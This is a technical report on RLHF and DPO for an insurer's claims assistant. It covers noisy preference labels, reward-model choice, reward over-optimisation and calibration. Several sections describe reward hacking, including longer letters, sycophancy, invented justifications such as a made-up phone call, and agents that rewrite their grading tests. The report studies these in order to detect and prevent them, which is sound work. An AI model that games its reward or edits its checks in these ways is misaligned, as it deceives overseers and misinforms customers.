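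Random disagreement mainly shrinks the gaps between reward scores. If one letter is plainly better but adjusters mark 10% of such pairs wrongly, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. With 20% wrong it is 1.4, and with 50% wrong it is zero and no correction can recover which letter is better. Because the ideal solution depends on reward divided by β, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate, which it estimates at 5–20% for most real data.

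Errors in real preference data are rarely spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about ambiguous requests, and that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels. Consistent errors in one field can also affect how a reward model judges replies in others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), reward models trained on 1,000 bad pairs from one field came to favour harmful replies in other fields.

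Training on preferences also handles lasting differences between adjusters poorly. If 60% of them like short letters and 40% like full explanations, a strongly trained model will write short letters nearly every time. If they split evenly, the reward model scores both styles equally, just as it would if nobody cared about length. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparing pairs of replies alone can't reveal such groups, and that raters would have to rank at least three replies.

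The insurer should give two adjusters the same 200 pairs and ask them separately which decision is right and which letter reads better. When they disagree about the decision, the written rules often have a gap, which the insurer can fix before paying for more comparisons.

### Whether a public reward model works in a specialist field

An insurer could save the cost of comparisons by downloading a reward model that somebody else has trained. RewardBench 2 tests such models on facts, mathematics, safety and other general skills, mostly by asking them to pick the one good reply out of four. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, used 1,331 pairs of replies about Chinese law, and *PRMB* (2026) used counselling conversations. Two popular reward models from Skywork appear in all three:

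| Starting model | RewardBench 2 | Law, pairs | Counselling, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| Guessing | about 25% | 50% | 50% |

The Llama version scores highest on the general benchmark but is clearly worse in both specialist fields. Qwen may have an advantage on legal questions in Chinese, but the general ranking would have misled anyone choosing a model for this work.

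Huang and colleagues found that a strong general assistant, simply instructed to judge legal replies, did better than a trained specialist judge. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the right reply 86.9% of the time, and 91.8% when it was also given a reference answer. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% without training. After training on 39,000 legal pairs, it scored 79.0% as a judge that writes out its verdict, but only 73.0% as an ordinary reward model. Giving the untrained model a reference answer helped more than training, raising its score to 82.3%.

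Buckley and colleagues had more success with far less data. They tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the 19-point diagnostic rubric, agreement rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 scored replies, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results may differ because Buckley and colleagues trained on scores from the physicians they wanted to imitate, whereas the legal training pairs came from replies scored by GPT-5.2. If so, a hundred letters scored by the insurer's own adjusters could be more useful than thousands scored by another model.

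House style is even harder for a reward model to guess. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in style, and the best model chose correctly 70% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models predicted individual users' preferences 70–75% of the time, while a judge given the users' actual criteria did so 98–99% of the time. An insurer that wants a particular tone should give the grader a written description of it.

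An accurate grader may still be a poor one to train with. Malik and colleagues found that PPO worked much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even if the reward model had a top score. Two differently post-trained versions of the same Llama base model were enough to cause the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models using judges that either reasoned first or answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the judges that answered at once produced better writers in seven of eight settings. A larger AI evaluator rated the stories, so people might not agree with the ranking. The insurer should still choose between graders by having adjusters read letters from the models trained with each one.

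### What changes in the model's replies

Instruction tuning makes a model's output more like the letters in its data, while preference training can move it beyond those letters towards anything that scores well. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, show both effects at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They used GRPO with AI judges and rubrics. Only in the last stage did they add penalties for length, invented facts and business risks, such as promising too much. "Risky replies" below are failures on a test set that targets these risks.

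| Version | Overall score | Dialogue quality, out of 5 | Risky replies | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.0 | 3.28 | 31.1% | 158 |
| After instruction tuning | 71.1 | 3.81 | 11.1% | 164 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 4.25 | 13.6% | 212 |
| Final version | 83.6 | 4.03 | 8.7% | 156 |

Replies grew by 29% in the first round of reinforcement learning, then shrank once training penalised length. Longer replies are a common side effect because they tend to look more helpful to raters, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The model's tone also changed, and people mistook the final version for a human in 60.5% of tests, up from 47.5% after instruction tuning. Raters who like a confident manner can also teach a model to sound more certain than it should.

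The scores come from judges similar to those used in training, so the live tests are better evidence. In community support, the instruction-tuned version raised the share of conversations that users marked as resolved by 11.8% over ByteDance's existing model, and the final version raised it by 28.9%. For livestream questions, the gains were 8.1% and 18.4%. The tests compared each version with the existing model, not with the other version, and the final version had also had more instruction tuning, so the difference between their gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

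Preference training can also change which requests a model refuses, since a preference pair can mark a needless refusal as the worse reply. A public reward model may favour refusals that don't suit an insurer. The top model on RewardBench 2 scored 96.7% on judging when to refuse harmful requests but 66.3% on judging whether a reply followed an exact instruction. Training on its scores might make the claims assistant more careful about dangerous advice without making it better at following the £5,000 rule.

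Preference training is also likely to reduce variety. If adjusters open their letters in five different ways, instruction tuning teaches the model all five in roughly the same proportions. Preference training favours whichever opening scores highest, even if its higher score is an accident. Suppose the starting model writes two equally good letters equally often. If the reward model happens to score one of them 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, the ideal model writes that letter 95% of the time. With no KL penalty, it would write only that letter, as Raheja and Pochhi show.

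Such accidental preferences are common enough to measure. Malik and colleagues had reward models score several right answers and some wrong ones to questions like "Name a color of the rainbow". For a perfect result, a model had to score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers. The Llama-based Skywork model scored 81.2 out of 100 and the Qwen-based one 72.9.

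The insurer may welcome some of this uniformity, because customers with the same claim should get the same decision. But a customer who writes three times will notice the same sentence of sympathy in every reply. Too little variety also stalls GRPO, because near-identical letters get near-identical scores. The insurer can check for lost variety by generating twenty letters for each of a few claims, before and after training, and counting how many different explanations they contain.

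## How far to optimise before true quality falls

A reward model trained on a few thousand of the adjusters' choices will score some letters wrongly. Training the language model to score higher usually improves its letters at first but eventually makes them worse, while the score keeps rising. The insurer can't tell from the score when quality starts to fall, so it needs another way to decide when to stop training.

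### Why the highest score is partly error

In best-of-N sampling, the insurer sends the highest-scoring of several letters. Each score is the letter's true quality plus an error by the reward model. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 letters will score about 2.5 on average, but its true quality will average only about 1.25. The other half of the score is error, because picking the highest score favours letters that the reward model overrates.

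This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that with normally distributed errors the real share of a high score is:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Under these assumptions, choosing from more letters still gives a better letter, though true quality rises less than the score. True quality falls only if some errors are much larger than a normal distribution would produce. Suppose one letter in 1,000 mentions an invented phone call with the customer, and the reward model gives it a score of 10 because of this, although its true quality is −3.

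| Letters per claim | Chance that a flawed letter wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.6 | 1.18 |
| 128 | 12% | 4.4 | 1.25 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 8.1 | −1.10 |

Reinforcement learning makes many attempts across thousands of claims, so it can come across a rare flaw even though no insurer would write 1,024 letters for one claim. It then makes that flaw more common.

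Gao and colleagues expect errors like this to cause most of the fall in true quality in practice. Training makes the replies less like the ones the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops improving the answers.

### Two curves and their peaks

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

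The gold score typically rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe it well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The number a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while b fell steadily as the reward models got larger.

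The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
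| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the original paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,024. Suppose the gain in true quality with the insurer's reward model is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 letters per claim. Sixteen letters already give a gain of 0.90. With a reward model like this, computing costs would probably stop the insurer from generating more letters before over-optimisation became a problem.

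Cost doesn't limit reinforcement learning in the same way, because the insurer pays for the training once and every later letter costs the same however far the model was optimised. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, since many of the changes it makes don't affect quality. A KL limit in nats that suits best-of-N therefore won't suit PPO.

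Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. They found the reinforcement learning formula by trying several shapes, and it doesn't hold close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

Both formulas describe averages, and single requests can behave very differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest, but the gold model scored that answer much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000, its top answer was about a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't show what happens when the people who label the replies are wrong.

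Other findings matter for an organisation with little data. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Reward models now start from much stronger language models, so the insurer may need fewer comparisons, but new ones are still likely to help more than repeating old ones.

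### The same peak in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL penalty and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

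With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. With a weak penalty, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest was less prone to decline, and hardly declined at all with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected replies.

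This happens because the comparisons don't cover most possible replies. Suppose one adjuster prefers letter A to letter B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probability of both letters by the same factor. A model can meet this condition by writing each letter half the time, or by nearly always writing letter C, which nobody has read.

The figures that a DPO program reports during training don't show when quality starts to fall. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the share of pairs that a model ranked correctly was a good indicator of the quality of its summaries. Penalising length didn't stop quality from peaking and then falling.

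### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Gao and colleagues saw this in their results but couldn't find a clean formula for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

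Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible replies, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given reply would be a candidate answer to a new request. The value of p represents how much judgments about one claim help with another.

The proof gives two limits on the gain in true quality, and the smaller one applies. The first depends on K. A model that chooses replies without any information about their quality gains nothing on average. If true quality is normally distributed, moving K nats away from such a model gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

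The second limit comes from M. The comparisons include at most 2M different replies, and on average only 2pM of these are candidates for a given request. Nothing is known about any other reply, so its expected quality is the average. The best of n draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln n) on average, so even if the comparisons identified the best of the 2pM candidates, the gain would be at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). The exact proof adds 1 inside the logarithm to cover requests with no known candidates.

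Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the limit, so the formula can't be tightened by more than that. It suggests setting the budget K to roughly ln(1 + 2pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one extracts nothing more from them and may allow a flawed reward model to start doing harm.

The table applies the rule to the insurer. Each cell gives the budget and then the largest possible gain in standard deviations of quality.

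| Assumed overlap p | 5,000 comparisons | 50,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4 nats, 2.2 | 4.6 nats, 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats, 3.0 | 6.9 nats, 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 nats, 3.7 | 9.2 nats, 4.3 |

If p is 0.01, best-of-16 is well below the ceiling that 5,000 comparisons support. Best-of-1,024 exceeds that ceiling, but would be below the one for 50,000 comparisons. If adjusters make 20 comparisons an hour and cost £40 an hour, the extra 45,000 comparisons would cost £90,000 and raise the ceiling by only 0.7.

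The insurer has to assume a value for p, because p is a theoretical simplification that nobody can look up for a set of claims. The gains are also upper bounds, and a real reward model could fall far short of them. A limit of 4.6 nats would probably be too strict for PPO.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with M, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. This model compared 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each one, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach on 128 new requests, with up to 8,192 replies per request.

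For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When realistic noise changed about a third of the labels, the √(ln M) curve still explained around 95%, though ln M fit very slightly better for the smallest model. This is strong evidence for steeply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

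Aouad and colleagues used no human raters and didn't train a policy. They tested only best-of-N and a method that reweights existing replies to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. They chose the best N using the gold score, which an insurer can't do, and they fitted the height of the peak but not the KL budget at which it occurs. They drew 4,800 of their comparisons from just 16 requests. An insurer would spread 5,000 comparisons over thousands of claims and might learn more from them.

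### How the judge changes the peak

The October 2026 scaling study by Raychev and colleagues compared AI judges that answer at once with judges that reason first, and followed each story-writing model past its peak. By the end, models trained with judges that answered at once had lost an average of 60 Elo points (Elo is a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess), while those trained with reasoning judges had lost 130.

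In one case, a writer model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and ended at 501. Another writer model, trained with the same judge model before it had learned to judge, ended at 542. Unless someone stopped the first run near its peak, training the judge would have brought no gain in the final score.

Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Among the judges that answered immediately, the best one for a writer with 4 billion parameters had 14 billion. An insurer with a small letter-writing model may therefore need a larger model to judge it.

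Further training of a reasoning judge raised its agreement with the gold evaluator from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version produced a better writer. Of the five KL penalties that Raychev and colleagues tried, the weakest produced the highest-rated stories, so a strong penalty can hold back a model that is still improving.

These ratings come from another AI model trained on Reddit votes. A different AI judge compared the two kinds of writer and, in 42 of 80 cases, chose the ones trained by judges that answered at once. That split is too even to show which kind is better.

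### Signs of over-optimisation

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a reward score that rises while people's opinion of the letters gets worse. To check for this, the insurer can save a version of the model at regular intervals and have adjusters compare letters from different versions without knowing which is which. If adjusters truly prefer the earlier version 55% of the time, it will still fail to win a majority in about 18% of tests with 100 comparisons. With 400 comparisons, which would cost about £800, that falls to 2.5%.

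Cheaper checks for signs of reward hacking can show when to run that test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists length, formatting, emojis and particular phrases among the features that models learn to exploit. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues adds sycophancy and made-up justifications.

| Possible sign | What the insurer can measure |
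|---|---|
| Longer letters | Average length for each saved version |
| Stock phrases | Share of letters with the same opening line |
| Sycophancy | Decisions on test claims where the customer is wrong |
| Invented justifications | Statements in the letter that nothing in the file supports |

None of these signs proves that true quality has fallen. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories had the same opening line at the point where the gold evaluator rated the writer highest. The repetition didn't coincide with a fall in the rating, though the insurer might still object to it.

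The insurer can also test the reward model for weaknesses before training starts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an ordinary reward model on pairs of replies in which the worse one was deliberately longer and better formatted. The model chose the better reply only 33.6% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length. The insurer could write fifty such pairs of letters in a few days.

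More capable models may cause problems that none of these measurements would detect. Wang and colleagues describe models that exploit an AI judge's biases, and agents that rewrite the tests used to grade them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. If the claims assistant can edit case files, the grader should read a copy that the assistant can't change.

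### What the remedies recover

**Early stopping** is the simplest remedy. It can recover the model's peak quality but can't raise it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a Llama 2 model, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model above those from a full run and a run with a KL penalty.

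*EvalStop* (2026) describes a way to automate the decision to stop on platforms that run many training jobs. It stops a run based on separate evaluation scores, regardless of the reward. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimising, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules were to stop at a fixed point or when the loss levelled off. One stopped far too many healthy runs, and the other caught only about half as many bad ones. The method hasn't yet been tested on real training runs.

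**Ensembles** use several reward models in the hope that they won't all overrate the same letter. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Suppose five such models score an honest letter 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.9, and a letter with an invented phone call 3.5, 3.2, 0.3, 2.9 and 0.6. The letter with the invented call has the higher average, 2.1 to 1.9, but the honest letter wins by 1.7 to 0.3 if only the lowest score counts.

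Coste and colleagues removed over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling, with up to 12,500 replies, by using the lowest score from several reward models or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their average score. Final quality, as measured by a gold model, was about 30% higher than with a single reward model. When they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement was about 75%, but a plain average no longer prevented over-optimisation.

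In PPO, ensembles reduced the problem, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably lowering quality. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and quality fell considerably. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models, which makes this remedy affordable for an insurer. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If the adjusters tend to choose long letters, all five models will probably learn to favour them.

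**A reward model that relies less on surface features** deals with some of those shared errors. Duan and colleagues built one that explains each score with a few hidden factors, and its correlation with length was 0.12 instead of 0.49. In best-of-N tests, its scores stayed in line with a gold model's as KL divergence grew, while an ordinary reward model's did not. They also used it to train a Llama model with PPO. Two experts compared 50 pairs of replies, preferring the trained model in 51% of their judgments and the untrained one in 31%. This is one of the few tests in this area with human judges, but it is small and doesn't compare the new reward model with an ordinary one.

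**Fresh comparisons** address the cause more directly, because adjusters judge the kind of letter the model writes now. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, each round gains (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)). The total gain is b × d × ln k more than that of a single run over the same distance, assuming a and b stay the same in every round.

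Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model as the judge. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave by far the best results. Restarting the policy from the instruction-tuned model each round was also safer, because a policy that had over-optimised early often failed to recover. With money for 5,000 comparisons, the insurer might therefore collect 2,500 at first and keep the rest for two later rounds.

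Huang and colleagues try to get a similar benefit without new labels. Their reward model also takes the policy's internal states as input, and they update it during training. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2–8.0%. But the updates assume that the responses the reward model scores highest are better than those it scores lowest, so they can't correct it if it already gives a high score to an invented phone call.

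**An added supervised loss** continues instruction tuning on good replies during preference training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this. Many different reward models can fit the same limited comparisons. A cautious method would train against one that fits them well but scores the model being trained as low as possible relative to a baseline, and the paper argues that the supervised loss has this effect. The theory doesn't predict how much quality an insurer would recover. But the insurer already has the adjusters' letters, so it could run DPO with and without the added loss and have adjusters compare the results. In the earlier example with letters A, B and C, the added loss would penalise a model that wrote only C, because A and B would become less probable.

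## What the training does to confidence and truthfulness

Even if the insurer stops training at the right moment, its claims assistant will decide some claims wrongly. These errors do much less harm if the assistant has low confidence in them, because the insurer can send low-confidence decisions to an adjuster. But training can make a model more accurate while making its confidence a worse guide to which answers are right.

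### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Its confidence can be measured from the probabilities it gives to tokens, from a figure it states when asked, or from behaviour such as hedging. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that one of these can be well calibrated while another isn't. Customers see only what the assistant writes, while the insurer's software may also be able to read the token probabilities.

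The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Suppose the assistant decides 100 claims:

| Bin | Claims | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 51 (85%) | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 0.05 |

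calibration error = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

A low error doesn't make the confidence useful. If the assistant gave every claim 77% confidence, its overall accuracy, the error would be zero, but the insurer couldn't tell which claims to check. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It would be 0.5 for the assistant that always reports 77%, and 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one. For the assistant in the table, AUROC is 0.64 if all claims in a bin have the same confidence.

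An insurer will probably have to measure a model's calibration for itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports on any of the nine recent models or model families they checked, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why likelihood favours honest odds and reward favours certainty

Suppose the policy covers 70% of claims of a certain kind, and nothing in the files shows which ones. If the model gives "covered" a probability of p, its average loss on that word during instruction tuning is:

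loss = −0.7 × ln p − 0.3 × ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's confidence matches the true probability. Base models learn from the same kind of loss, so they should also tend to be well calibrated.

Reinforcement learning might instead give a reward of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The average reward is then:

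reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p = 1. A model that wrote "covered" 70% of the time would be right on 58% of these claims, while one that always wrote it would be right on 70%. Even if the policy covered only 51% of them, p would still rise to 1. A weak KL penalty barely restrains this. With β at 0.1, p would still rise from 0.7 to 0.99. DPO has a similar tendency, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between chosen and rejected replies widens.

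Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, offer a proof that a model with the highest possible reward always writes the same reply to a given prompt. This is slightly overstated, since a model could divide its probability among several right replies and score just as well. But a claim usually has only one right decision, and in those cases the reward does push the model towards certainty.

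The argument for likelihood also has limits. The model copies the adjusters' mistakes, as with the borderline leak claims. And the argument is only about token probabilities, so it doesn't show that the model will tell a customer when it is unsure.

Comparisons of finished models fit the theory. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but it also raised calibration error from 0.06 to 0.22, with an increase in all six models. The models' developers had used both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show which raised the error.

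### One model trained in three ways

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) ran a cleaner test at Amazon, training the same model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data with instruction tuning, GRPO and DPO. They took 5,000 examples from each of seven tasks, including school mathematics, trivia and sorting news articles, and trained for 1,600 steps with each method.

For tasks with fixed labels, the researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included examples of this question.

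| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Instruction tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Instruction tuning greatly improved calibration. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but calibration error fell with both methods, and only DPO's AUROC got worse. They explain later in the paper that the error fell because the models became more accurate while their confidence stayed extreme.

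Reward can make a model too doubtful as well as too certain, as the trivia results show. Xie and colleagues divided each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group, both the GRPO model and the instruction-tuned model got 44% of answers right, but the instruction-tuned model's average confidence was 46% and the GRPO model's was 1%. The theory predicts this, because "No" is the better bet when an answer has a 44% chance of being right, and rewarding good bets pushes the probability of "Yes" towards zero.

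The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the theory. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results show that instruction tuning can repair calibration, but not how much reinforcement learning damages a well-calibrated model. The DPO data was also crude, since every rejected reply for mathematics and trivia was blank. That is very different from an adjuster's choice between two letters.

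Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems that a program could check. On one competition test, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five tests, calibration error based on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. But a version of the measure that counts only overconfidence, using groups of answers with similar confidence where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

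Stated confidence changed differently. It became less overconfident, but its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. An insurer that looked only at calibration error would have missed both problems.

Xie and colleagues also found that the source of the training answers affected accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 92.5% of the school mathematics problems. Instruction tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered this to 83.1%. They then had the model attempt each training problem several times and trained it on the first attempt that reached the right answer. Accuracy rose to 94.6%, probably because these solutions kept the model's usual way of reasoning.

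They recommend a short round of this kind of instruction tuning after reinforcement learning. The insurer could have its assistant decide closed claims, keep the correct decisions as training letters, and add examples in which the assistant judges whether a decision is right. Nobody has shown that this preserves what a model learned from an organisation's own preference training, so the insurer should check the letters again afterwards.

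### Trusting an answer because it is its own

Asking the assistant whether its decision is right is also a problem because models tend to be more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six models a question with a proposed answer, placing the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and keeping everything else nearly identical. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

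A sycophantic model should prefer the user's answer, which is the opposite of this result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having written an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

The model's confidence was also incoherent. Each question had four options and only one could be right, so its confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

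Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. Some of this gain was almost automatic, because three of the four options were wrong and anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The error also fell, but by less, on mathematics and on questions without listed options. The method takes almost no extra work, so the insurer could put each draft decision into a new conversation as a text to check, and ask for a confidence estimate there.

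### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The best-known evidence that post-training makes models less reliable concerns what they do when they don't know the answer. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking information such as a timetable, each phrased in 15 ways.

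The study measured three things, starting with whether models fail on the questions that people find hard, which would let users predict the errors. Models did fail more often on hard questions, but no model family had a range of easy questions that it answered without error. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

Answers became more stable under rephrasing, although the wording still changed the results for some questions. **Avoidance**, which means giving no answer, fell sharply in the models trained with instruction tuning or human feedback, and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The trained models gave more right answers than the raw models, but also many more wrong ones. Models generally didn't decline more often as questions got harder.

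People couldn't make up for this by checking. Participants who judged the models' outputs for Zhou and colleagues often accepted wrong ones. They made few enough errors for their checking to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

Some of the avoidance lost in training had no value, because a base model that rambles instead of answering counts as avoidant. Part of the change therefore came from models learning to respond at all. The trained models' remaining refusals were more often admissions of ignorance, which is an improvement. The BLOOM models had instruction tuning but no human feedback, so RLHF can't be the only cause of the drop in avoidance. Zhou and colleagues thought the pattern might come from developers' aims, since training had usually penalised answers that hedged.

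These models are now several generations old, and later results support that explanation. Zhou and colleagues calculated wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes nearly the same ratio for current models, using factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The firm calls this ratio a hallucination rate. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

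Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's results page, lists 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. A model with 1.7 billion parameters comes next at 8%, so a model doesn't need to store many facts to identify questions it can't answer.

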